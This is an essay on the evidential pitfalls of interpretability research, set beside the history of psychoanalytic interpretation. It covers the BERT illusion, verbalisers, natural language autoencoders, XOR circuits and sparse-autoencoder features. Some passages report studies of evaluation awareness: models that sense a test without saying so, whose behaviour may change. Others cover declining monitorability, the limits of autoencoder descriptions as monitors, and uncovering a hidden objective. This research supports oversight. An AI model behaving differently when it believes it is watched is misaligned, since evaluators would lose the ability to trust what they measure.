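Even so, suggestion is not always the best explanation of what a patient says. Breuer argued that many of the causes his patients recalled were probably real because they were so insignificant and so oddly linked to the symptoms. An analyst is unlikely to have hinted at such a memory, and if relatives confirm the event, suggestion explains the memory poorly. But the event could have happened without causing the symptom.

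### Where the researcher's choices enter

Interpretability researchers can settle part of the answer in advance through their choice of texts, contrasts, categories and examples, even though they cannot influence a neuron by suggestion, as an analyst can influence a patient.

In the contrast-pair method, a researcher runs the network on two sets of prompts meant to differ in one respect, subtracts one set's average activations from the other's, and names the resulting direction after the intended difference. The subtraction nearly always yields some direction. If the prompts that ask for honesty are also longer, the "honesty" direction will partly reflect length. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made a direction for "being tested" from a prompt that told Anthropic's model Claude it was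 being tested and a matched control prompt. Matching reduces this problem, but the two prompts must still differ in wording as well as in any belief they induce.

A probe takes its categories from whoever labelled its training examples, and the network may divide the texts differently. If most of the messages labelled "deceptive" are about money, a probe that detects the topic of money will score well. Comparing the probe with one trained on random labels, or on a network with random weights, can expose some of these errors, but not a confound that the training and test examples share.

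### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The best-known demonstration that a dataset can supply the pattern a researcher finds is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a study of a Google language model from 2018. The researchers sorted sentences by how strongly they activated a given neuron in the final layer and looked for what the top ones shared. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and recounted historical events, and those from novels described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. The network was the same each time, but a researcher who had used only one of these sources could have confidently published a label for the neuron based on that source's pattern.

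To measure how common this was, the team used 624,712 sentences from four collections. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which collection a set came from, but not whether it held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or randomly chosen sentences.

| What the ten sentences were | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | They disagreed |
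|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators agreed on far fewer patterns in the random sentences, so they were not just imagining them. But random directions yielded patterns about as often as neurons did. As evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit, finding a pattern therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.82, or about 1. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

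Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of neighbours ranks highest in each. The annotators' occasional misjudgements add to the effect.

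Some directions did track a word more steadily. In about 27% of the neuron-word pairs the team tested, the word's frequency in the novels rose or fell steadily as the neuron's activation increased. Only 7.4% of pairs showed such a trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. The paper therefore distinguishes concepts that hold everywhere from those that hold only within one dataset, and recommends testing every label on several datasets.

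Reading only the top ten sentences makes this problem worse, because a concept may fit them but not the thousands of sentences that activate the neuron moderately. The 2021 study examined one small model. Most researchers now label SAE features instead of single neurons, but they still often begin by reading top-ranked texts from one collection.

### When a model writes the label and grades it

When a language model labels a feature from the texts that activate it most, researchers often score the label with a second model, which may be a copy of the first. Using only the label, the second model predicts which further texts will activate the feature. The score measures how well its predictions match the real activations.

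The activations come from the network under study and can contradict the label, so the test is not circular. But if the texts used to test the label come from the same collection as those used to write it, a label that holds only in that collection will still score well. The two models also interpret phrases such as "legal language" similarly, so a vague label can score well and still mislead a human reader.

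The risk grows when the grader compares the label with another model's judgement rather than with activations. In the work of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one Claude model wrote the texts that started the training, another judged whether the resulting claims were true, and a third graded the reports of automated investigators. As a check on one task, two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97%. For the investigators' reports, the researchers found that an existing rubric gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, the kind their own method supplies, so they added a clause to credit it. They adjusted the grader until it matched their verdicts on 22 reports and then froze it. The change may well have been fair, but the human verdicts came from the people who had built the method.

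### Descriptions of activations in words

Some newer methods don't use a list of example texts. Instead, a researcher copies an activation from the model under study (the target) into a second language model (the verbaliser), which describes the activation or answers a question about it. But the verbaliser has also learned a great deal about the world from its own training. If it correctly describes a passage as being about a country whose currency is the dollar, that information may have come from the target's activation or from the verbaliser's training.

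Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tried to separate these sources by testing two methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that has had no extra training, while LIT trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations. On six kinds of factual question used in earlier evaluations, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, LIT averaged 0.64 with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. The same Llama model also scored 0.64 when given only the original text. These questions therefore could not show that either method extracted anything from the activations beyond what was in the text.

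The team then invented people and trained a target model on their biographies. In one version each person's attributes fitted the stereotype suggested by the name, in another the team shuffled the attributes, and in the third they made up both the people and the attributes. They also varied what the verbaliser knew. The table gives the range of scores over six attributes, such as home country and favourite food.

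| What the target model had learned | What the verbaliser had learned | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the names | Nothing about these people | 0.00–0.42 | 0.01–0.72 |
| Shuffled attributes | Nothing about these people | 0.00–0.27 | 0.00–0.08 |
| Invented attributes | Nothing about these people | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Invented attributes | The same invented world | 0.18–0.47 | 0.15–0.33 |
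| Nothing about these people | The invented world | 0.24–0.50 | 0.12–0.45 |

The last row is the most damaging, because the target had learned nothing about these people and a faithful description of its activations should have scored zero. The verbaliser gave the invented facts about as often as when the target had learned them. Some of these hits may be luck, because the larger invented dataset allowed at most ten values for each attribute, and Patchscopes counts as correct if the answer appears in any one of many outputs. Either way, the hits came from the verbaliser. Li and colleagues worked with models of about 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the result extends to larger ones.

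The wording of a question can also influence a verbaliser's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained verbalisers to answer questions about an activation and found that simple rewording shifted the scores by up to 10%. One of these verbalisers produced a made-up rationale about memorable brand names when asked about a request concerning electronic locks. Freud's remark about the balloon applies here too, since a question about whether the model thinks its user is Russian already suggests an answer.

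### Reconstruction as a kind of cure

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid questions by using a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Its verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a short text *z*, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns *z* back into an activation *ĥ*. Training rewards both for making *ĥ* close to *h*. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

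where *h̄* is the average activation and E denotes an average over many activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Their NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not infer from a high reconstruction score that the text is true. That inference would assume that only a true description lets the reconstructor recover the activation, just as the tally argument assumes that only a true interpretation leads to a cure. They point out that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or to relate to what the activation contains. They also find that the verbaliser makes false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat through training.

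An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense, so the team first trained it on texts in which Claude imagined what a language model must be "thinking about" as it read a passage. They write that their prompt to Claude "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a summer 2026 project from the MATS research programme, tested how much those starting texts matter. The team trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the starting texts, which Claude wrote. When they ended every text with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, training removed it within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into the wording, mentions fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

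False content survived training far better. The team asked Claude for starting texts in which every statement was false, and the NLA trained from them reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary NLA. A language model then checked the claims in the descriptions against the input text. It judged 0.7% of them plausible for the NLA started on false texts and 7.6% for the ordinary one, whose figure had fallen from 21% during training. So training discards words that do not help the reconstructor, whether they are true or false, and can keep false words that do. One likely reason is that the false texts still quoted the passage's last word correctly, which gives the reconstructor much of the information it uses. The team adds that Anthropic's NLA for a far larger model does better, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details plausible.

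Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can settle the matter. Let *V* be the verbaliser and *R* the reconstructor, and let π be any reversible relabelling of texts, such as one that swaps "cat" and "treaty" throughout. Replace *V* with a verbaliser that applies π to its output, and *R* with a reconstructor that first undoes π. Then

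*R*(π⁻¹(π(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*)),

so every reconstruction, and with it every score, is exactly as before. A person who reads the text at face value now reads different claims.

Denamganaï also measured how much readers learn from real descriptions. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Google's Gemma-3-12B, he had a true account written and made false versions by altering one or two of its claims. Automated readers then ranked the accounts. Their gain is measured on a scale from 0%, the result with shuffled evidence, to 100%, a perfect ranking. With Qwen, readers picked out the right conversation with gains of 58% to 74%. When a language model had to tell the true account from the altered versions, its gain from the descriptions was only 12% with Qwen and about 25% with Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. A relabelling of the kind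 in the proof did not explain the failure. In a further test, a probe could detect from the activations whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

There is also good evidence that verbalisers do read activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbaliser had trained only on the original model. Given the same text, it produced a different description for each of three fine-tuned copies, which it could not have done by reconstructing the text or drawing on its own knowledge alone. A model built to hint at one word probably keeps that word active throughout, whereas a fact about an invented person may not be present in the activations a researcher reads. This could explain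 why the result differs from the zeros that Li and colleagues found.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also intervened on Claude when it was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit imagery in the NLA's description with mouse imagery, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then switched to a rhyme such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. They also uncovered a model's hidden objective with an NLA, but this is less clear evidence that the NLA reads activations. They built that NLA from the model itself, so the verbaliser already had the knowledge it later reported.

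### Where the comparison with suggestion gives out

Studying a network's weights does not change them, so they cannot shift to suit the researcher's expectations. Most of the errors described above therefore come from how researchers select data or interpret results, and a colleague who suspects the dataset can repeat the analysis on another one the same afternoon.

The comparison is closer when researchers ask a model about itself. Its answer depends on the wording of the question and on training that may have rewarded agreeable replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that when a model is asked afterwards whether it thought it was being tested, it may infer the answer from cues it had not put together at the time, and it may not answer honestly.

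Signs of a test can also change the behaviour that researchers want to explain, which is a particular difficulty for interpretation. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the forum writer cheema (2026), cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, internal readouts connected Claude Mythos 5.2's sense of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. A language model assigned these scores from the readouts, so the doubts about automatic grading apply to them too. As cheema points out, the scores also do not show how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

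A model may show no outward sign that it is aware of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their NLA to Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations and found signs of test awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of them. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. They then had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to resemble ordinary requests. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone puzzling over a laboratory result. Measured awareness fell or stayed level on all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

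## Several explanations that fit equally well

Even analysts who had no influence on what a patient said could disagree about what it meant. Philip Seitz, of the Institute for Psychoanalysis in Chicago, spent three years with a group of analysts trying to agree on interpretations. He describes this in a chapter of Gottschalk and Auerbach's *Methods of Research in Psychotherapy* (1966). They interpreted the same case material independently, met weekly to compare what they had written, and then tried again. Two interpretations counted as agreeing only if the whole group said so. Seitz calls the results "strongly negative" because the independent interpretations rarely matched.

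In one trial, five of the analysts studied a filmed interview in which a woman consultant questioned a patient whose own analyst had unexpectedly left. All five thought the analyst's absence had set off the patient's conflict. Three said the motive troubling him was hostile rivalry with the analyst. The fourth said it was a wish to please the consultant, who kept urging him to be aggressive, and the fifth said it was passive homosexual feelings towards the analyst. They agreed even less about how he was defending himself. Eight two-hour meetings on the interview turned up, if anything, more disagreements.

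The group found it easier to agree about long stretches of material than about single dreams. But Seitz observes that the interpretations became more abstract as the stretches grew longer, which made it easier to fit different ones into a general scheme. Such agreement is easy to reach for the same reason that a broad label fits more texts than a narrow one.

Seitz thought that one main reason for the failure was overdetermination, the analysts' term for a single piece of behaviour having several motives. The same remark might express both rivalry and passive longing, and either might be a defence against the other. He concluded that the interpreters were "only partly right" rather than wrong. He also suggested that the group had worked on early sessions, when patients' defences still hid most of what the analysts were looking for. The first explanation is that the interpretations differed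 because the patient was complicated, and the second is that they differed because the analysts had too little to go on.

### Too little evidence or too many causes

Interpretive flexibility is the freedom to fit more than one explanation to the same evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates two sources of it in research on neural networks. The first is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. For example, the translation neuron could be a "doctor" neuron or a "male" neuron, and a few sentences about male nurses would show which it is. The second is overdetermination, where the system contains several causes, each sufficient to produce the effect. More sentences of the same kind would not help in this case, because all the causes are present and operate together.

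The paper recommends that researchers reduce underspecification by restricting which explanations they consider, for instance by allowing only very simple probes. It says that to deal with overdetermination, they have to run more informative tests on the system, usually by intervening on particular parts.

Analysts use "overdetermination" more loosely. Seitz includes motives that support one another and motives that conflict, and he does not claim that each would have produced the behaviour alone. An analyst can therefore accept two of the group's interpretations at once. Rival explanations of a network often can't both be accepted, because they may assign different steps to the same neuron.

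Underspecification and overdetermination can both destroy identifiability, the property that the evidence allowed by a method singles out one explanation. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if different values of its parameters always lead to different distributions of data. Someone who knows only the combined weight of two parcels cannot tell 3 kg and 5 kg from 4 kg and 4 kg, however often they repeat the weighing. For explanations of networks, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines the total error of an explanation *e* as an average over questions *q* about the network:

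*L*(*e*) = Σ μ(*q*) *D*(*q*, *e*),

where μ(*q*) is the weight the researcher gives to a question and *D*(*q*, *e*) is how far the explanation's answer is from the network's. The task is identifiable if exactly one of the admissible explanations has the lowest error. If two explanations give the same probability to every result, the likelihood ratio between them is always 1, and no amount of such evidence favours either.

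### A tiny network with thousands of explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability guarantee a unique explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network had only six neurons between its input and output, in two hidden layers of three, so the team could list every possible circuit.

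The researchers tested two common research strategies. One is to find a circuit and then work out what it does. They ran each candidate circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits reproduced XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading passed if a cut-off could divide the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s that matched the gate. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 acceptable readings, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

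The other strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "the first and not the second, or the second and not the first". The team looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps of these two algorithms, and tested each placement with swaps, which apply activation patching to the neurons that supposedly hold a step. If the placement is right, the network's output should match the algorithm's output when the same step is swapped. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match. There are four possible inputs, so each step has 16 swaps. The team found 159 placements with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

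A second XOR network in the paper's appendix shows how such readings can differ. In one circuit of five neurons, a neuron in the second hidden layer is least active when the inputs differ, more active when both are 0 and most active when both are 1. With a low cut-off, this neuron detects that the inputs are the same, and the output neuron inverts that result. With other cut-offs, the neuron beside it detects that the inputs differ, and the output neuron copies that result. Both readings match the activations on all four inputs, but they differ on which neuron determines the output.

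Other differences are less important. Two of the 24 readings listed for this circuit differ only in what the output neuron would do if both neurons feeding it were at 0, which never happens on the four inputs. Two of the formulas that fit the same network are the same calculation in different notation. The headline counts are therefore higher than the number of substantially different explanations, but merging the near-duplicates would not remove the disagreement about which neuron matters.

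Méloux and colleagues then repeated the study on many networks, training them on several logic gates and varying the width of the hidden layers. As the width grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm.

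### Two pathways to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through, in general terms, an even smaller system in which overdetermination makes a common test fail. An input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes copy it, so *A* = *X* and *B* = *X*, and the output *Y* is 1 if *A* or *B* is 1. Either node alone would be enough to make *Y* equal *X*.

A researcher tests a circuit by setting every node outside it to 0. The circuits {*A*}, {*B*} and {*A*, *B*} all still give *Y* = *X*, so all three have error 0 on ordinary behaviour. Only the empty circuit fails, because it always outputs 0.

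Suppose that *X* is 1 half the time, and that the researcher gives equal weight to five questions: what the network does when left alone, and what it does when someone sets *A* to 0, *A* to 1, *B* to 0 or *B* to 1. Setting a node has no effect on a circuit that lacks it. The table gives the share of cases in which each circuit's answer is wrong.

| Question | What the network outputs | {*A*} | {*B*} | {*A*, *B*} | Empty circuit |
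|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | *X* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *A* set to 0 | *X* | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *A* set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| *B* set to 0 | *X* | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *B* set to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

With the extra questions, {*A*, *B*} is the only circuit without error, so the task has become identifiable.

Choosing the simplest circuit could not have achieved this. The smallest circuits that reproduce ordinary behaviour are {*A*} and {*B*}, with one node each. Swapping the names of the two nodes would leave the network unchanged, so any rule that does not mention a node by name must rate the two circuits equally. A researcher who prefers small circuits will also discard {*A*, *B*}, the best answer here, before asking the questions that favour it.

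Adding questions can never enlarge the set of explanations that fit perfectly, since any explanation that fits the longer list also fits the shorter one. But more than one explanation may remain, as in the XOR network, where all 159 placements had already passed every swap. IIA is calculated for one proposal at a time, and two incompatible proposals can both score perfectly. Choosing interventions is also harder in a large network than in the two-pathway example, where it is obvious which nodes to set. A backup pathway in a large network may operate only on certain inputs, and researchers do not know beforehand which interventions will expose it.

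### Features that depend on the random seed

SAEs have a similar problem on a much larger scale. Training an SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If a language model has one true set of features and SAEs find it, changing the seed should make little difference to the features an SAE learns.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They matched each feature in one dictionary with its best counterpart in the other and compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An SAE has one set of weights for detecting features and another for rebuilding the activation. A feature counted as shared if it had the same counterpart under both sets of weights,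 with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, each had about 131,000 features but shared only 30% of them. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in one still had no match in any of the other eight.

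Many of the unmatched features had good labels. One responded to definite articles and other common words in legal and formal texts. Its label scored 0.91 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict which passages would activate the feature. The nearest counterpart in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and its label scored 0.46. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have found the first feature. On average, though, features that appeared in more SAEs had better labels.

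Larger dictionaries had a smaller fraction of their features in common, and longer training raised that fraction. An older type of SAE was more stable than the popular TopK type, which keeps only a fixed number of features active at once. Earlier studies had found that more than 90% of features in GPT-2 were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries of the older type.

Two dictionaries with different entries may both be correct, since each may contain only some of the model's real features, just as two short English dictionaries contain different words. Paulo and Belrose say that a single run probably misses interpretable features. Their result undermines any claim that one SAE lists everything a model represents, and any inference that a concept missing from the dictionary is also missing from the model. They recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition"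 of the activations.

### Neurons or learned directions

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence. He had helped write *Zoom In*, which introduced the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks this neuron detects a V shape found in both.

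A "neuron pole" is the positive or negative half of a neuron's range. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though it studied a different model with cruder tools.

He attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new functions during training that develop from its original one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could reasonably call these patterns unrelated, but its training history shows a connection, so researchers can use that history to decide between the two descriptions.

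But "offshoot" is a flexible word, and an ingenious reader can connect almost any two concepts. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing. His claim would be easier to test if researchers said in advance which new offshoots would count as unrelated, or asked raters to judge whether pairs of concepts are related without knowing which pairs shared a neuron.

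In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This does not rule out a neuron serving unrelated concepts on different occasions. *Media Monitor* also gives two sceptical reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals.

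*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the forum writer inneratom-ai (2026), describes a test from a companion paper by Cammarata's colleagues. They kept only the most active neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), set the rest to zero and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In one model, keeping about 7.8% of the neurons in the parts they tested raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Supporters of the neuron view can correctly cite the falling share, and critics can correctly cite the rising number, but neither figure shows whether each neuron has a single meaning.

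Activations alone cannot settle whether neurons or sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are the right unit of explanation, because the same activations are exactly a list of neuron values and approximately a sum of SAE features. Neurons have the advantage of being part of the network, whereas an SAE is a second model whose features depend partly on the random seed used in training. But if the network uses a concept through many neurons together, a direction in activation space may describe the concept's effect more accurately than any single neuron.

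### Whether it matters that rivals remain

One reply is that an explanation need not be unique. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian terms, which refer to different underlying quantities but give identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention this example and allow that someone who cares only about prediction and control may not mind having several explanations. They also point out that researchers routinely write about discovering "the circuit" for a behaviour, which presupposes that there is only one.

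How much uniqueness matters depends on where the competing explanations disagree. In the two-pathway system, {*A*} is enough to predict *Y* from *X*, but not to switch the behaviour off, because *B* still produces it after *A* is removed. {*A*} and {*A*, *B*} therefore imply different experimental results, while the physicists' two formulations always imply the same ones.

Other researchers do want a single true account. In a philosophical paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires its intermediate steps to match too. They also argue that researchers can recognise a faithful explanation, adapting the "no miracles"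 argument for scientific realism. If an explanation successfully predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations pass causal tests of what they represent, they think it would be a miracle if the explanation were not approximately true.

The XOR study weakens this argument but does not refute it. Thousands of incompatible explanations succeeded there by the usual criteria, and at most a few can be true. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to succeed at every layer and to be tested with interventions. The circuit explanations in the study only had to match activations on four inputs, and an algorithm could be mapped onto the network while ignoring some neurons. A realist can therefore accept the result and demand stricter tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that someone who believes in a true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out,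 so identifiability matters more to realists than to anyone else.

Another fair objection is that toy networks may mislead. Four inputs are very little evidence, while a language model has to handle an enormous variety of text with the same parts. One of the study's results supports the objection. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network of fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, and showed no clear change after that. Adding noise to the inputs during training reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400.

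However, the number of explanations rose steeply with network size, and real models are much larger. The team also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so the extent of the problem there is unknown. The problem has already appeared outside studies designed to find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi open their paper on evaluating explanations with the example of two research teams that, in 2023 and 2024, published apparently valid explanations of the same model that described inconsistent mechanisms.

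Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own answer is that explanatory virtues can decide between such rivals. An explanatory virtue is a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true, and they collect a dozen or so from the philosophy of science. One is accuracy, the fit to the data in hand that their hard-to-vary score rewards, and another is fruitfulness, the probability that an explanation gives to data that arrive later. Precision measures how narrowly an explanation concentrates its predictions. Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation *E* accounts for observations *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ together than one at a time:

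CoEx(*E*) = log [P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ|*E*) / (P(*x*₁|*E*) × … × P(*x*ₙ|*E*))].

Seitz's group had a similar aim when it came to prefer interpretations that accounted for all of a patient's dream and associations over those that covered only part.

These virtues help researchers choose between rival explanations that make different predictions. An interpretation that fits one dream and fails on the next loses accuracy, and a feature label that works only on the texts used to write it is not fruitful. But all four virtues depend only on the probabilities that an explanation gives to observations, so two explanations that give the same probability to every possible observation tie on all four. The researcher must then rely on simplicity or on background beliefs about which explanation was more plausible to begin with.

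Researchers can measure an explanation's simplicity by the number of things it posits, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can rank explanations differently. In the XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simple or sparse circuits did not single out one explanation. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an otherwise different explanation. Training rewards a network for correct outputs, so it may not use the simplest mechanism.

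When several explanations still fit equally well, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. For the two-pathway system observed only in ordinary use, researchers would report that either pathway suffices and that the data are consistent with both. In a larger network, the list may be too long to print, but researchers can still report whether each part appears in all or only some of the explanations they found.

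## What an explanation must do better than

Researchers need to know how well each explanation they report would have fitted if there had been nothing to find. A success rate means little by itself. A clinic's 70% recovery rate is impressive if only 20% of similar people recover without treatment, but not if 68% do.

### The comparisons that psychoanalysis lacked

In 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck argued that about two-thirds of neurotic patients improved markedly within two years whether or not they had psychotherapy. Wampold (2013) credits him with making the effectiveness of therapy a central question. By the 1960s researchers had most of the methods they needed to study it. They could randomly assign patients to a therapy or to an untreated group, such as a waiting list, and compare the results. By the mid-1970s there were hundreds of such studies, but researchers still disagreed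 about whether therapy was effective.

A waiting-list group controls for spontaneous recovery but not for the placebo effect. Testing whether the content of the interpretations matters would require another group, whose analysts gave wrong interpretations.

*Psychoanalysis in times of plurality of sciences* describes a more recent trial, the LAC study, which recruited 554 chronically depressed patients in four German cities. The investigators compared long-term psychoanalytic therapy with long-term cognitive-behavioural therapy, assigning some patients at random and letting others choose. This design can show which treatment helps more, but not whether the analysts' interpretations were true.

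Freud's general claims also lacked comparisons. In his letter to The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum objects to Freud's statement that the tendency to forget disagreeable things is "quite universal". Freud offered no statistics, and he knew of contrary cases, including his own memory of a childhood humiliation by his father. A long list of forgotten unpleasant events would not support the claim, because people forget most pleasant events too. Testing it requires comparing the two rates of forgetting.

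### Luborsky's control passages

The American psychotherapy researcher Lester Luborsky looked for a comparison within the treatment itself. In *The Symptom-Context Method*, Luborsky and Auerbach (1969) used the method to study how symptoms form during psychotherapy. Luborsky's later book of the same title (1996) explains that the method uses symptoms that appear during a session rather than patients' memories of their symptoms. One example is momentary forgetting, in which a patient loses a thought just before saying it. Luborsky and Mintz (1974) investigated the conditions in which this happens in *What Sets Off Momentary Forgetting During A Psychoanalysis?*

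The method has four steps:

1. The researchers find each point in the session records where the symptom appears, and take the passage just before it.
2. They take control passages from the same patient's sessions, at points where no symptom followed.
3. Judges who do not know which passages are which rate all of them for qualities such as anxiety or helplessness.
4. The researchers compare the two sets of ratings.

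The judges might look for helplessness. According to *Supportive Expressive Dynamic Psychotherapy of Depression*, Freud held in 1926 that an expected and remembered state of helplessness sets off a symptom. Suppose the judges find helplessness in 60% of the passages before a symptom and in 55% of the control passages. The likelihood ratio is then only 0.60/0.55, or about 1.1, because this patient talks about helplessness a great deal. An analyst who read only the passages before a symptom might consider Freud's theory well supported.

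The judges have to be blind because anyone who knows that a symptom is coming can easily find signs of it. *Accuracy and confidence of training therapists' recognition of sessions before sudden gains* used a similar design to study sudden gains, which are large improvements between one therapy session and the next. Four raters read case notes from sessions just before a gain and from control sessions, without being told which were which. They could not tell the two kinds of session apart, and were slightly overconfident. Something important may still have happened before the gains, but it was not obvious enough for the raters to recognise from the notes.

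In 1986 Luborsky offered evidence that he thought should lessen Grünbaum's concern about Freud's method of inference. Grünbaum (1988), in *The Role of the Case Study Method in the Foundations of Psychoanalysis*, maintained his objection to causal conclusions drawn from free association. This objection has less force against the symptom-context method, which compares how often a theme appears before the symptom and in control passages, rather than relying on where a patient's associations lead. Both sets of passages come from the same treatment, so any steady influence from the analyst should affect both. But a difference would show only that a theme tends to precede the symptom. For example, a painful topic could cause both a patient's helpless talk and the forgetting that follows it.

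### The dead salmon

Interpretability researchers took a similar lesson from brain imaging. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict what the photographs showed. The error came from running many tests without correcting for their number. If an analysis tests 10,000 places and noise alone passes each test 5% of the time, about 500 will appear significant.

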